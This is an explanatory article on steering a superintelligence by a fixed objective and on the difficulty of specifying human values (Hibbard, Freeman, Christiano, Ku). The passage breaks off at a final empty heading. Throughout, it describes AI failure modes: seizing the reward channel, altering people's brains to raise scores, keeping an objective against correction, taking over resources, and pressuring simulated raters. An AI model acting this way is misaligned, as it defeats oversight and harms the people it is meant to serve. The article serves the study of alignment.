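# Steering a Superintelligence by a Fixed Objective: How It Would Work and What Makes the Objective Hard to Specify

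## What it means to steer a superintelligence by a fixed objective

Steering a superintelligence by a fixed objective is a proposed method of controlling an artificial system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Designers would give the system an objective function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and from then on the system would act to make that number as high as possible. Nobody would need to supervise its individual decisions, but the designers would have to get the rule right before they switched the system on.

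In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be quite sure it is the purpose they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats that passage as an early version of the problem researchers now call value alignment. Much of the later discussion goes back to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014); Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

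### Outcomes, utilities and actions

An outcome is a complete way for things to turn out, side effects included. A utility function U gives each outcome o a number, higher for better. The system cannot pick an outcome directly. It picks an action, usually without knowing for certain where the action leads, so it also needs a model of the world that supplies P(o|a), the probability of outcome o given action a. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each available action, and takes the action with the largest total:

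a* = argmax over a of Σₒ P(o|a) U(o)

("Argmax" picks out the action at which the sum is largest, as opposed to the sum itself.)

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer and points out that nothing in the task rules out covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. In the following toy version, which uses invented numbers, the system chooses between a slow plan and a fast one.

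| Outcome | Utility | Probability, slow plan | Probability, fast plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure, no other damage | 100 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cure, biosphere damaged | 20 | 0 | 0.7 |
| No cure | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The slow plan scores 0.6 × 100 = 60. The fast plan scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 34, so the system chooses the slow plan. If the designers had forgotten about the biosphere and given both kinds of cure 100, the fast plan would score 90 and the system would choose it, even though its forecasts would be the same.

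The designers would have to get the sizes of the gaps between utilities right as well as the order of the outcomes, because the system weighs those gaps against probabilities. If they rate the damaging cure at 60, still well below the clean one, the fast plan scores 62 and the system chooses it again. The two plans tie when the rating is about 57. Only the overall scale is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change the choice.

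The formula comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, such as being able to compare any two gambles and having no circular preferences, chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Utility Functions*, a guide for theorists of artificial general intelligence, suggests in its abstract that this mathematics of "hyper-rational people" may suit future superintelligences rather well. It also lists awkward cases: utility functions that are unstable, that the system can modify, or that go with preferences violating one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem describes how a consistent agent would choose, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine people build will be consistent.

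A reward function differs from a utility function, and confusing the two causes much misunderstanding. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward from the reward function. Gabriel and Ghazavi list the usual parts of such a system: a policy (its way of behaving), the reward signal, a value function that estimates how good a situation will be in the long run, and often a model of the environment. In the cancer example, a utility function would depend on tumours, whereas the reward might be a scanner reading. Soares argues that a sufficiently intelligent system working for reward would behave as intended only until it gained decisive control over the channel that delivers the reward. Soares therefore wants goals stated in terms of outcomes. After training, a system may also pursue a goal that differs from the reward function its designers used.

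### One system, with the objective set beforehand

The scheme in its pure form has a single system in charge. It has no rival of comparable power, and nobody can correct it afterwards. This changes what a mistake costs. In the toy example, operators who saw the first damaged forest would ordinarily stop the system and change 100 to 20. If they have lost the ability to stop it, and no other system can hold it back, the 100 stays. (A maximiser may also have reasons of its own to keep its objective as it is.)

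This scenario assumes there will be one such system, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, rejects much of the thinking behind that assumption. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he dismisses the idea that a small team working in secret could reach superhuman AI by itself, because the problem is hard enough to need the whole scientific community. He also expects people to remain in charge of systems that solve problems better than they do, much as a professor directs a gifted doctoral student, and says "we will still be their boss". His argument about secrecy is a reason to doubt that a handful of people could take a surprise lead, but it has less force against a large company or a state that pulls ahead openly. The professor's authority also depends partly on the support of a university, and the single-system assumption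 removes any such support.

"Fixed" means that people set the objective before the system acts and do not change it later. The system's behaviour can still change, because a maximiser revises its plans as new facts alter P(o|a), even though U stays the same. Designers could specify the objective in advance as a finished table of numbers, or as a method for working out the numbers that the system then applies. If they specify a method, the system's estimate of what people want may shift for years while the method stays the same.

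### Three ways to specify an objective

Designers can write the objective directly, let the system learn it from data, or define it as the result of a procedure.

Sebastian Benthall made an unusually pure attempt at direct writing. After hearing Bostrom speak at Berkeley, Benthall asked in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* what one would want an omnipotent machine to optimise. To keep clear of disputes about intelligence, he called the machine a "supercontroller", meaning something arbitrarily good at achieving whatever objective its programmers had explicitly coded. The revised proposal, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, has the machine maximise

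g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

where u describes the universe and h describes humanity at the moment the programmers set the objective: its DNA and neural architecture, its culture, perhaps the whole record of its history. D stands for logical depth, which is roughly the least computing time it takes to produce a description from a program that nobody could shorten. A random string is shallow, because a program can simply contain it and print it. A string that records the answers to a long run of hard puzzles is deep. D(u/h) is the depth that remains for someone who already has h. The score is therefore high when a universe takes a great deal of computation to reach and present-day humanity is a long head start towards it.

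Benthall compares two futures of equal depth. In one, human life and thought have continued for a couple of thousand years. In the other, crystal formations producing grey goo have overwritten everything human. Having h greatly reduces the work of reconstructing the first future but barely helps with the second, so g ranks the first higher. Benthall claims only that g is among the objectives that would not kill everybody, which he considers a good place to start. He also acknowledges that nobody can compute g, and leaves the question of how to approximate it safely for later.

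One commenter objected that a machine maximizing the formula would take h, scramble it repeatedly, as security software does to strengthen a password, and fill the universe with the output. Such a universe might be far easier to compute with h than without it, yet preserve nothing that anyone values about humanity. Benthall answered that scrambling h once and filling the universe with copies of the result would limit the depth; the reply was that the machine would just keep scrambling. Another commenter asked why, if somebody can write down h, the machine should not simply be ordered to preserve it. Benthall replied that describing everything that might matter is easier than saying what is essential. Nobody proved their case about the scrambling, and Benthall and his readers did not agree on what maximizing his one-line objective would produce.

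LeCun's version of direct writing is an engineering design, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes as an architecture of six modules. The world model predicts what a proposed sequence of actions would bring about. A cost module turns the prediction into a single number for the agent's "discomfort" (cost is utility with the sign reversed). An actor module searches for the sequence with the lowest estimated cost and outputs its first action. The cost module has two parts: a trainable critic, which learns to predict future costs, and the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired and immutable. The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

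The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that in August 2025 LeCun again proposed wiring AI systems so that they can only pursue their goals, within guardrails. His examples of guardrails included subservience to humans, empathy and "Don't run people over". In *World Models*, a June 2026 talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) described a task objective that outputs a positive number until the task is done and zero afterwards, together with guardrail objectives that the system can apply at every step of a plan. He called such a system intrinsically safe and said that nobody could jailbreak it, because "it can do nothing but optimize the guardrail objectives and the task objective". Makers of language models have to rely on fine-tuning instead, which he thinks users can always get around.

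How much that guarantees depends partly on how the designers write the guardrails. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that when safety requirements are entered as penalties in a reward function, optimisation may trade violations against gains elsewhere. The 2022 design allows this trade, since it counts violating a hard-coded constraint as another source of discomfort. If breaking a rule adds 50 to the cost and the shortcut lowers it by 60, the agent breaks the rule. A limit that the search may never cross would prevent the trade, but it would cover only the harms somebody had thought to write down, and would work only as well as the world model predicted them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes from experiments with safety costs that a plan can satisfy the system's internal limit on cost even though the model has misjudged the real cost, or the designers have left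 a relevant harm out of the specification. A critique of the architecture, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, also identifies the intrinsic cost as the source of the problem. What to put in the cost is still an open question, because LeCun's argument is only about the agent obeying it.

LeCun does not find this alarming. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed that year's rogue-agent incidents, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on leaky and badly designed sandboxes. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. The agents were not built to his design, so the incidents are not evidence against it. Still, a capable system doing exactly what people asked, in a place where they did not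 want it done, is close to what worried Bostrom and Russell. LeCun's proposal also differs from the full scheme because people keep giving the system new tasks, and only the intrinsic cost and the guardrails stay fixed.

The case for learning an objective starts from how poorly hand-written rules work for some other tasks. Soares observes that nobody can write a good formal criterion for spotting a cat in a video, yet programmers can train a recogniser to do it. Similarly, a system could build a causal model of the world, rate the outcomes it might bring about, and adjust the ratings whenever it received labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. The analogy is limited because a cat recogniser classifies images, which come in a known format, while a value learner has to classify outcomes. Soares leaves open what a data set of outcomes would contain.

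An indirect definition depends less on the labels. In Soares's sketch, the designers mark off one part of the system's world model as the model of its operator, write explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and have the system re-rate outcomes by those preferences. A system that understands people well may already have information that nobody remembered to label, such as that people care whether a happy-looking figure has a brain. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a more ambitious procedure of this kind, in which the objective is roughly whatever humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The categories overlap, since Benthall wrote g by hand but relied on h to contain human values somewhere, without his having to specify where.

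### Why the objective seemed to decide everything

Part of the scheme's appeal is that it follows from how computer scientists usually define intelligence. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted by Gabriel and Ghazavi, defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. On that definition a machine needs an objective, and its designers are the obvious people to supply one. The scheme also has a practical appeal. Soares says a superintelligence would be useful because it could find plans its programmers never imagined. Programmers cannot include such plans in a list of permitted actions, but they can try to specify what the plans should achieve. The objective is also the last thing people get to decide if their control ends when the system starts, as in Wiener's case.

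Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell each concluded that the choice of objective matters a great deal. Bostrom argued that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended would still pursue it only if built to do so. Yudkowsky held that humans have many values, that no short formula generates them, and that leaving out just one could ruin a future that had all the rest. Russell warned that an optimiser will often push whatever its objective omits to extreme values, and he later favoured machines that remain uncertain about the objective.

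All this assumes that greater intelligence would not by itself correct a bad objective. Bostrom calls the underlying claim the orthogonality thesis. As *Utility Functions* puts it, raising a system's intelligence "does not shrink the set of utility functions it could have". In the formula for a*, intelligence improves P(o|a) and the search through possible actions, but U is specified separately and nothing else in the calculation revises it. In the toy example, better forecasts would only have made the system surer of the fast plan. Soares compares this with people, who learn that natural selection tied sexual pleasure to reproduction but do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent, because understanding the process that produced them gives them no motive to serve it. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) applies the thesis to present-day systems, arguing that added capability does not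 reliably fix an under-specified objective and that designers need a separate layer to assess whether the system should be optimising it at all.

The orthogonality thesis claims that a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals, not that it probably would. A training process that produces intelligence could well favour some goals over others. People who believe that any sufficiently rational agent would discover moral truths and be motivated by them reject the thesis outright. But if harmful goals are even possible, designers cannot count on intelligence to supply good ones and have to supply them some other way.

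To steer a superintelligence by a fixed objective, its designers have to turn observations of people into an objective, separate what people want from their mistakes, and combine the wishes of many people who disagree. The resulting objective will be an approximation, so it has to stay safe even when the system maximises it hard. It also has to refer to the world rather than to the system's own measurements. Training then has to produce a system that actually pursues the objective, and keeps pursuing it after redesigning itself.

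## Turning a model of human behaviour into an objective

A behavioural model is built from observations of people and predicts what they would do, say or approve of. Machines are good at learning to predict, and people leave plenty of evidence about themselves, so several researchers have proposed that such a model could supply the objective nobody can write out by hand. But even a perfect prediction of someone's next action only gives probabilities for what she might do, and a maximiser needs a score for every outcome. The designers have to add a rule for turning the predictions into scores, and the proposals differ mainly in that rule.

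Take a woman who says she wants to give up smoking, lights a cigarette every evening and plainly enjoys it. A system with an accurate model of her might treat her in any of these ways:

| Rule the designers add | What earns a high score | What the system does in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signs of happiness | Smiles, laughter, a contented voice | Brings her cigarettes |
| Copy her choices | Acting as she would act | Lights a cigarette |
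| Infer her aims | Achieving whatever her behaviour seems to be for | Brings cigarettes or hides them, depending on whether it takes the smoking for a wish or a lapse |
| Ask a simulated version of her | What she would endorse after thinking for a very long time | Probably helps her to stop |

The system makes the same predictions about her in every row, so making them more accurate would not help the designers choose a row.

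### Rewarding signs of happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed governing machines by emotions instead of laws. He thought that laws like Isaac Asimov's, such as "a robot may not injure a human being", would always be ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. Under his proposal, engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into a much more capable machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. The capable machine would also learn to predict future happiness and give weight to its predictions, so a painful operation could score well if the patient is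 likely to be happier a year later. Hibbard suggested adding measures of health and wealth.

He saw some of the dangers himself. Maximising average happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore asked for something closer to a mother's love, which values each child and directs effort where a child needs it, but he did not say how to turn that into a formula.

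Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence wired in this way would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The recogniser is trained on real people and may be very accurate about them. But a superintelligence can make objects unlike anything in the training data, and it searches for the object that gets the highest score from the recogniser using the least material. The recogniser's training doesn't guarantee that this object is a person. Yudkowsky compared the recogniser to a US Army neural network that, in a much-repeated story, learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones when its trainers wanted it to spot tanks.

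Hibbard replied in 2006 that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions far too accurate to mistake a molecular picture for a face. That may well be true of smiley faces, but engineers can only measure a recogniser's accuracy on the cases they have, and the maximiser searches for new cases after they have frozen the recogniser.

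A better recogniser also would not stop the system from altering people. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard conceded that his earlier proposal might lead an AI to change humans so that they express more happiness. In his illustration, a machine is rewarded for helping a man, then performs brain surgery on him so that it receives the reward whether it helps him or not. The recogniser has made no error, because the man is really smiling.

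Other critics doubt that a superintelligence would behave so stupidly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells the dispute and cites the reply that a system which reduces happiness to a count of smileys is hardly intelligent. In Heylighen's version, the AI notices that happy people smile and adopts smiling as its own measure of success, which would be a foolish inference. In Hibbard's proposal, though, the engineers choose the measure and build it into the machine. The machine could understand that smiles and happiness differ and still have no reason to prefer happiness.

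Heylighen makes a further argument that applies to every design in this family. He says nobody can specify a complete utility function, because real decisions involve a vast number of interacting variables and no physically possible computer could map and evaluate all their combinations. If he is right, no system will ever maximise human happiness exactly. But that gives little protection against a system that maximises something cruder, such as smiles, because a smile detector is easy enough to compute.

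### Copying what people would do

A more modest use of a behavioural model is to have the system act as the model predicts a person would. Designers collect records of situations and the actions people took in them. They then train the model until the probability q(a) it gives to each action a matches p(a), the frequency with which people take that action. To act, the system samples an action from q.

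The safety of this depends on a property of the training score. A common choice is

score = Σₐ p(a) log q(a)

Suppose a doctor who sees a certain kind of scan orders a biopsy 70% of the time. A predictor that assigns the biopsy a probability of 70% gets an average log score of −0.61 (using natural logarithms), which is the highest possible, while one that assigns it 90% gets −0.76. Once the predictor matches the doctor's probabilities exactly, a more powerful optimiser cannot raise the score, whereas a system scored on the number of smiles can always score higher by producing more of them.

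Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a human would be as well aligned as that human, but he denied that the same holds for a system that learns to maximise a person's approval. Imitation is also easier to check, because engineers can compare what the model predicts a doctor will do tomorrow with what she does. They have nothing comparable to check an inferred utility function against.

But the copy is also no better than the doctor. If she can't cure a cancer, an exact copy of her can't either, and Soares's main reason for wanting a superintelligence was to find plans that people had never imagined. A record of her work in a hospital also reveals little about how she would run a country.

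Copies could still work faster than the original, or in large numbers. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, has proposed using such copies in repeated rounds of training. In each round, a person works with many copies of an imitator, and engineers train a new imitator on what the whole team does. The next round uses copies of the new imitator. After the first few rounds, however, the system is mostly copying earlier copies, and an error in one round can pass into the next. The main dispute is whether the result would keep the original person's values while going far beyond their abilities.

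*Foom & Doom 2* applies the contrast to current systems. It argues that imitation makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from today's language models. It predicts that future AI will rely on reinforcement learning instead, and that systems trained this way will treat people as a resource to manipulate. That prediction is a forecast, but the trade-off behind it is real. To get past human performance, designers have to reward something other than resemblance to a human, and the ceiling on the training score then stops being a safeguard.

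### Inferring what people are trying to achieve

Suppose a man drives round the block five times looking for a parking space. A system that copied him would also circle the block, but a system that understood his aim could find the space directly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A system could then use that function to pursue a person's aims far more capably than the person can.

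In 2007 Tim Freeman set out a scheme of this kind and defended it on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. His AI would watch people, estimate how much each of them would gain or lose from each action it might take, and weigh the gains and losses differently. Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, gives every person two coefficients. The compassion coefficient c says how much the AI cares about helping that person, and the respect coefficient r says how much it cares about not harming them. In symbols, an action a scores

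S(a) = Σᵢ [cᵢ · gainᵢ(a) − rᵢ · lossᵢ(a)]

where the sum runs over people and each person either gains or loses.

Joshua Fox, another member of the list, asked why one coefficient wouldn't do. Freeman answered that an AI with equal coefficients for respect and compassion would behave like Robin Hood, taking money or even internal organs from one person whenever somebody else needed them slightly more. But if respect far outweighed compassion, the AI would tend to do nothing, because almost every action harms somebody a little. Freeman said that his own breathing uses oxygen that others could have had, and that an AI with a human metabolism and no compassion would probably kill itself to avoid this. He guessed that the coefficient for respect should be around ten times the one for compassion.

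Some invented numbers illustrate how the ratio works. Suppose c is 1 and a kidney is worth 10 to its owner and 30 to a patient. With r = 1, taking the kidney scores 30 − 10 = 20, so the AI takes it. With r = 10, the score is 30 − 100 = −70, so the AI leaves it. Now suppose that stopping a mugging prevents a loss of 60 to the victim and causes a loss of 4 to the mugger. With r = 10, this scores 60 − 40 = 20 and the AI steps in, but with r = 20 it scores −20 and the AI does not. Freeman wanted the highest ratio at which the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime. To find it, he proposed showing the AI videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of what the victims lost and the perpetrators gained.

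The coefficients penalise harming people but don't forbid it. If the patient will die without the kidney and the AI estimates the gain at 150, the score is still +50 with r = 10, and the AI goes ahead with the surgery. Freeman's stated aim was for the vast majority of people to be no worse off with the AI than without it. A ratio of ten helps with that only to the extent that the AI has estimated everyone's gains and losses correctly.

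Deciding how the AI should value future benefits was also difficult. Fox suggested discounting them at a constant rate per year. Freeman pointed out that an AI which discounts utility by 10% a year in an economy growing by 20% would keep putting everything off. A hundred units of benefit available now would become 120 next year, which the AI values today at 108, so it waits. The same calculation applies next year, so it waits again. He also did not know how to limit the AI's search through possible plans without a finite time horizon. He thought one solution might be for the AI to estimate how people discount the future along with their utilities.

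Freeman admitted that his paper had not yet made sense to anyone he hadn't explained it to personally. Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, judged that the scheme came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. His main complaint was that Freeman adjusted the parameters until familiar cases came out right, such as whether the AI would pay the grocer. Peter argued that an AI that can infer human utility will discover for itself whether property rights serve it, and that if they don't, people should perhaps accept whatever the AI has found to replace them. He would make an exception if nobody could check that the AI was improving people's lives, but in that case he thought people did not understand well enough what they meant by maximising utility. Peter's criticism is fair if the aim is to maximise total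 utility, but Freeman's aim was partly political. He expected people who were doing well to want to get rid of an AI that redistributed their kidneys, however good its reasons.

Peter also found no clear account of how the AI would get from behaviour to utility, the step that everything else relies on. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the person did and 0 to anything else fits every choice perfectly, but is useless for working out how to help them. The system therefore needs assumptions about which aims are plausible and what sort of mistakes people make. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a general preference for simple explanations can't supply these assumptions.

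### Asking a simulated person

If behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what people want, the system could ask them, or predict what they would answer if they had time to think properly. Bostrom calls this way of defining an objective "indirect normativity". *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, in which the utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good the writer would judge w to be after idealised reflection.

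In April 2012, Christiano tried to specify the idealised process exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). He did not offer it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise specification of a goal to clear what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning that a system could pursue it without caveats and without obviously causing a disaster. He presented the idea to the forum LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the long discussion there helps explain how it works.

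1. The designers choose one person and collect data about that person's brain, such as neuroimaging. They define H as the mathematical model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. Nobody carries out the search, because H only has to be well defined.
2. They define T, an ideal computer with unlimited resources. The definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would do, or a specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory.
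3. They define what would happen if H could use T for as long as necessary. Christiano expected the person to begin by making a pleasant place to work. The person might then create company, by emulating copies of themselves or other people, or by simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them. Together they would try to work out what should be done.
4. The whole hypothetical process ends by returning a number, U. The real AI's objective is to make U as high as possible.

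The AI can influence the number that comes out of the imaginary room because the people in the room have unlimited computing power. They can simulate the AI, watch how it reasons and choose the number accordingly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the output as a utility function instead, a natural way to summarise the scheme. Christiano preferred a bare number because it gives the people in the room finer control. For example, they could reward the AI for replacing itself with an entirely different sort of agent.

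The AI never runs the process either, but forms beliefs about what it would return. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody can count those primes, but their number is exactly defined, and the prime number theorem gives an estimate with a tiny relative error. Christiano hoped that an AI able to follow ordinary human reasoning would conclude, without calculating U, that torturing people would lower it.

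No known theorem describes a human brain's behaviour the way the prime number theorem describes the distribution of primes. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. They define H as before, but add a first step that searches by brute force for the data matching the hash. This defines the same U, and people can still see that torture is probably bad according to it. The AI can't work this out from the definition, because it can't break the hash. A goal can therefore be perfectly precise and still give the system pursuing it no usable guidance, and the commenter doubted that an AI with limited computing power would do much better with the raw brain scans. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow the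 models people have of each other, or ask them. The commenter objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could learn from people in this way, and that it was unclear what it should ask about torture when nobody knows how to formalise the word.

If the AI can't tell what U rewards, it might just gather resources until it can. Several commenters feared that it would consume the universe to do the calculation. Another thought this unlikely, because an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This commenter was more worried that the AI would never manage to do anything at all.

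#### Whose brain, and in what surroundings

Other objections would stand even if the AI could work out U exactly. The designers have to choose whom to simulate, the age at which the simulation starts, the surroundings, and how long the thinking lasts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each of these choices may strongly affect the answer, and that the designers would be making moral decisions while appearing to make technical ones. For example, they might leave hunger out of the model because hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly. But having been hungry may be part of why some people sympathise with others, and a simulated person who had never felt hunger might care less about famine. It is easier to argue about right and wrong, which people have done for thousands of years, than about the proper length of a simulation.

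The choices would matter less if all careful thinkers reached the same answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the correct utility function to a beacon that any traveller on the surrounding hills would eventually notice, but says such convergence, while possible, is too uncertain to stake the future of sentient life on. Divergence is at least as plausible. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that someone building an environment from nothing makes early decisions that shape all the later ones, so small initial differences could lead to very different answers.

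A long stay in the room might also change the person for the worse. One comparison in the same discussion is with kidnapping somebody and locking them in a box until they answer a moral question. They might become resentful, fall ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano thought unlimited computing power would solve most of this, since the person could have comfort and company. But a person who can create any companion or pleasure might put the work off for ever. Somebody also has to organise the simulated society and keep its values from drifting over what may be a very long time, and at the start there is only one person to do it.

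Christiano himself also worried that anyone who wakes up next to an infinitely powerful computer will soon realise that the situation is hypothetical, and that this discovery might change their views on how much hypothetical people matter. A related objection is that if the person's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people in the room may eventually direct the AI to serve themselves instead of the biological humans outside.

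#### Whether H is really a person, and whether the AI could bargain with it

The simplest program that fits data on a person's behaviour may not be a model of their brain. Christiano (2011) noted this in *Hazards for formal specifications*, before he published his own formalisation. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist mostly of that description and contain nothing learned about the person in particular. Similarly, if another agent is simulating the person, the shortest program may describe the simulator.

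The simulated people in the room can predict the AI, so it can influence them even if no signal ever passes between them. One commenter saw the whole scheme as a trade made through such predictions, in which the AI makes the real world pleasant and the simulated people return a high number. But the AI might equally use its influence to press them for a number that is easy to maximise. Another commenter answered that this pressure could be prevented if the process took no input from the AI and avoided simulating it. Christiano, however, was relying on the people inside to watch the AI at some stage.

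*An argument against indirect normativity*, a later LessWrong post, reports that Christiano accepted a further objection as serious. The post does not state the objection because it involved a kind of argument about threats that the forum had banned as dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe Christiano's approach was on the right track, but that blackmail would be a danger for many kinds of AI, with or without indirect normativity. The danger of blackmail is therefore a weak reason to prefer some other objective.

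Christiano later changed the definition. His basic concern was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract utility function. He also disliked relying on hypothetical people so unlike real ones. In the newer version, the AI predicts what people would say about their own futures while they live in the real world under its protection, and those people can pass the question on to their slightly wiser successors. These questions are closer to ones a capable AI would have to answer anyway. But Christiano acknowledges that people who notice that something went wrong in their past might keep quiet about it, because a correction would mean that they never existed.

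### Letting modelled people rate possible futures

Hibbard's later design, described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also puts questions to simulated people, but it asks a great many people and gives them much less time to think. He had come to believe that people can't write down their own values. In one kind of experiment he cites, researchers asked men to choose between photographs of two women's faces, then secretly handed some of them the one they had rejected. Many of these men happily explained why they had preferred it. Like Soares, Hibbard concluded that a machine should learn values from examples, and he pointed to the success of translation programs that work this way.

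Learning human values requires a powerful AI, which is dangerous until it has learned them, so Hibbard splits the work between two agents. The first only observes, looking for the model q that maximises P(h|q)φ(q), where h is the recorded history of people's behaviour, P(h|q) is the probability of that history under the model, and φ(q) is the model's weight before any evidence. Separate conversational programs provide material for h, and each talks to only one person so that none builds a model of society. The second agent uses the finished model to act.

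When the second agent considers a possible future f, it asks the model of each person d for a rating between 0 and 1, and then averages the ratings:

U(f) = (1/N) Σ_d u_d(f)

The agent puts the question to the model in ordinary language and reads the answer, so nobody has to understand how the model works inside. Hibbard compares the model's predictions to the way long-married couples finish each other's sentences.

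His first version had people living in the future rate that future. He saw that this repeated his mistake of 2001, because the agent could alter those people until they were delighted with everything, so he has people today do the rating instead. Suppose everybody rates ordinary prosperity 0.8, but a future in which the agent has operated on every brain gets 1.0 from the people living in it and 0.05 from people today. The agent would choose the brain operations if it used the future people's ratings, but not if it used the ratings of people today.

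The list of raters contains only people who exist now, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Anyone the model predicts will be dead stays in the average and counts as 0, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by letting dissatisfied people die.

The raters can only judge what they see. In Hibbard's design, the second agent builds an interactive audio and visual tour of the future, and the modelled person explores it before giving a number. The agent can't raise its score by tampering with the rater, but it searches an enormous number of futures for the ones that rate best, and some of those will look good on the tour without being good. Stuart Armstrong, who has written a good deal on learning human values, calls them siren worlds. The experiment with the photographs suggests another problem. If people will justify a choice they never made, their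 quick ratings of unfamiliar worlds may not be reliable either. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out such noise, which works for random errors but not for errors that most people share.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection to ratings of this kind, arguing that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values cannot be compared. Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it, but a rating of 0.2 records only the condemnation. Hibbard argues in defence that a utility function can express any set of preferences that is complete (it ranks every pair of outcomes) and transitive (if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C), and that preferences without these properties don't identify a best outcome. But people who think that liberty and comfort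 have no common scale are denying that their preferences are complete. Hibbard can reply that a machine in charge of the world still has to choose something. That explains why the machine needs a number, but it doesn't show that the number represents what anybody values.

Hibbard would regard it as a catastrophe if today's opinions ruled forever, and asks whether anyone would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. So the agent relearns people's values at intervals, and its procedure stays fixed while the learned values change. This somewhat weakens the protection against manipulation. The agent still can't raise its current score by changing people, but its actions shape the people whose ratings will guide it later.

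### Deriving a utility function from a brain's decision algorithm

The researcher June Ku has tried to base an objective more closely on the brain's internal workings than either Hibbard or Christiano did. Ku first wrote the proposal as set-theoretic code and published a more readable outline in 2019. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value.

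Ku assumes that the system already has a model of the world that includes the person's brain. The system examines how the brain works to identify the brain's decision-making algorithm, including what Ku calls higher-order criteria, which concern what to value and how to decide. The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes would be one. Ku at first hoped to extract these criteria and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. Instead, the system simulates many ways the brain might develop as it comes to satisfy its own criteria better, and combines the results using a procedure like a parliament's. A test Ku calls agential identity guards against developments that come from noise, bias or mere association, so that the outcome reflects the original person. Another procedure combines the results for different people.

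Christiano relies on the person in the room to notice distortions, whereas Ku includes a test for them in the definition. As Ku acknowledges, the brain still has to develop in some particular surroundings, and the test is meant to correct for their influence. It is hard to say how well it could do so. One reader objected that what counts as bias in one person may be taste in another, and that much of what makes people individual might fail the test. Ku answered that a change in values is a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria, so the test works only if the system can find those criteria in a brain.

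The early version also did no more than rank outcomes. Another reader asked how the system would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to cover gambles too.

A questioner in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred Christiano's design to Ku's in one respect, because Christiano's assumes less about the nature of ethics. The questioner also doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, since those views depend heavily on environment, particularly on contests for status. Some of those contests may make people want to fix their opinions so that further reflection can't change them. If that is right, two simulations of the same brain could satisfy its deepest criteria equally well and still disagree about what is good.

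### Predicting a judgement and judging rightly

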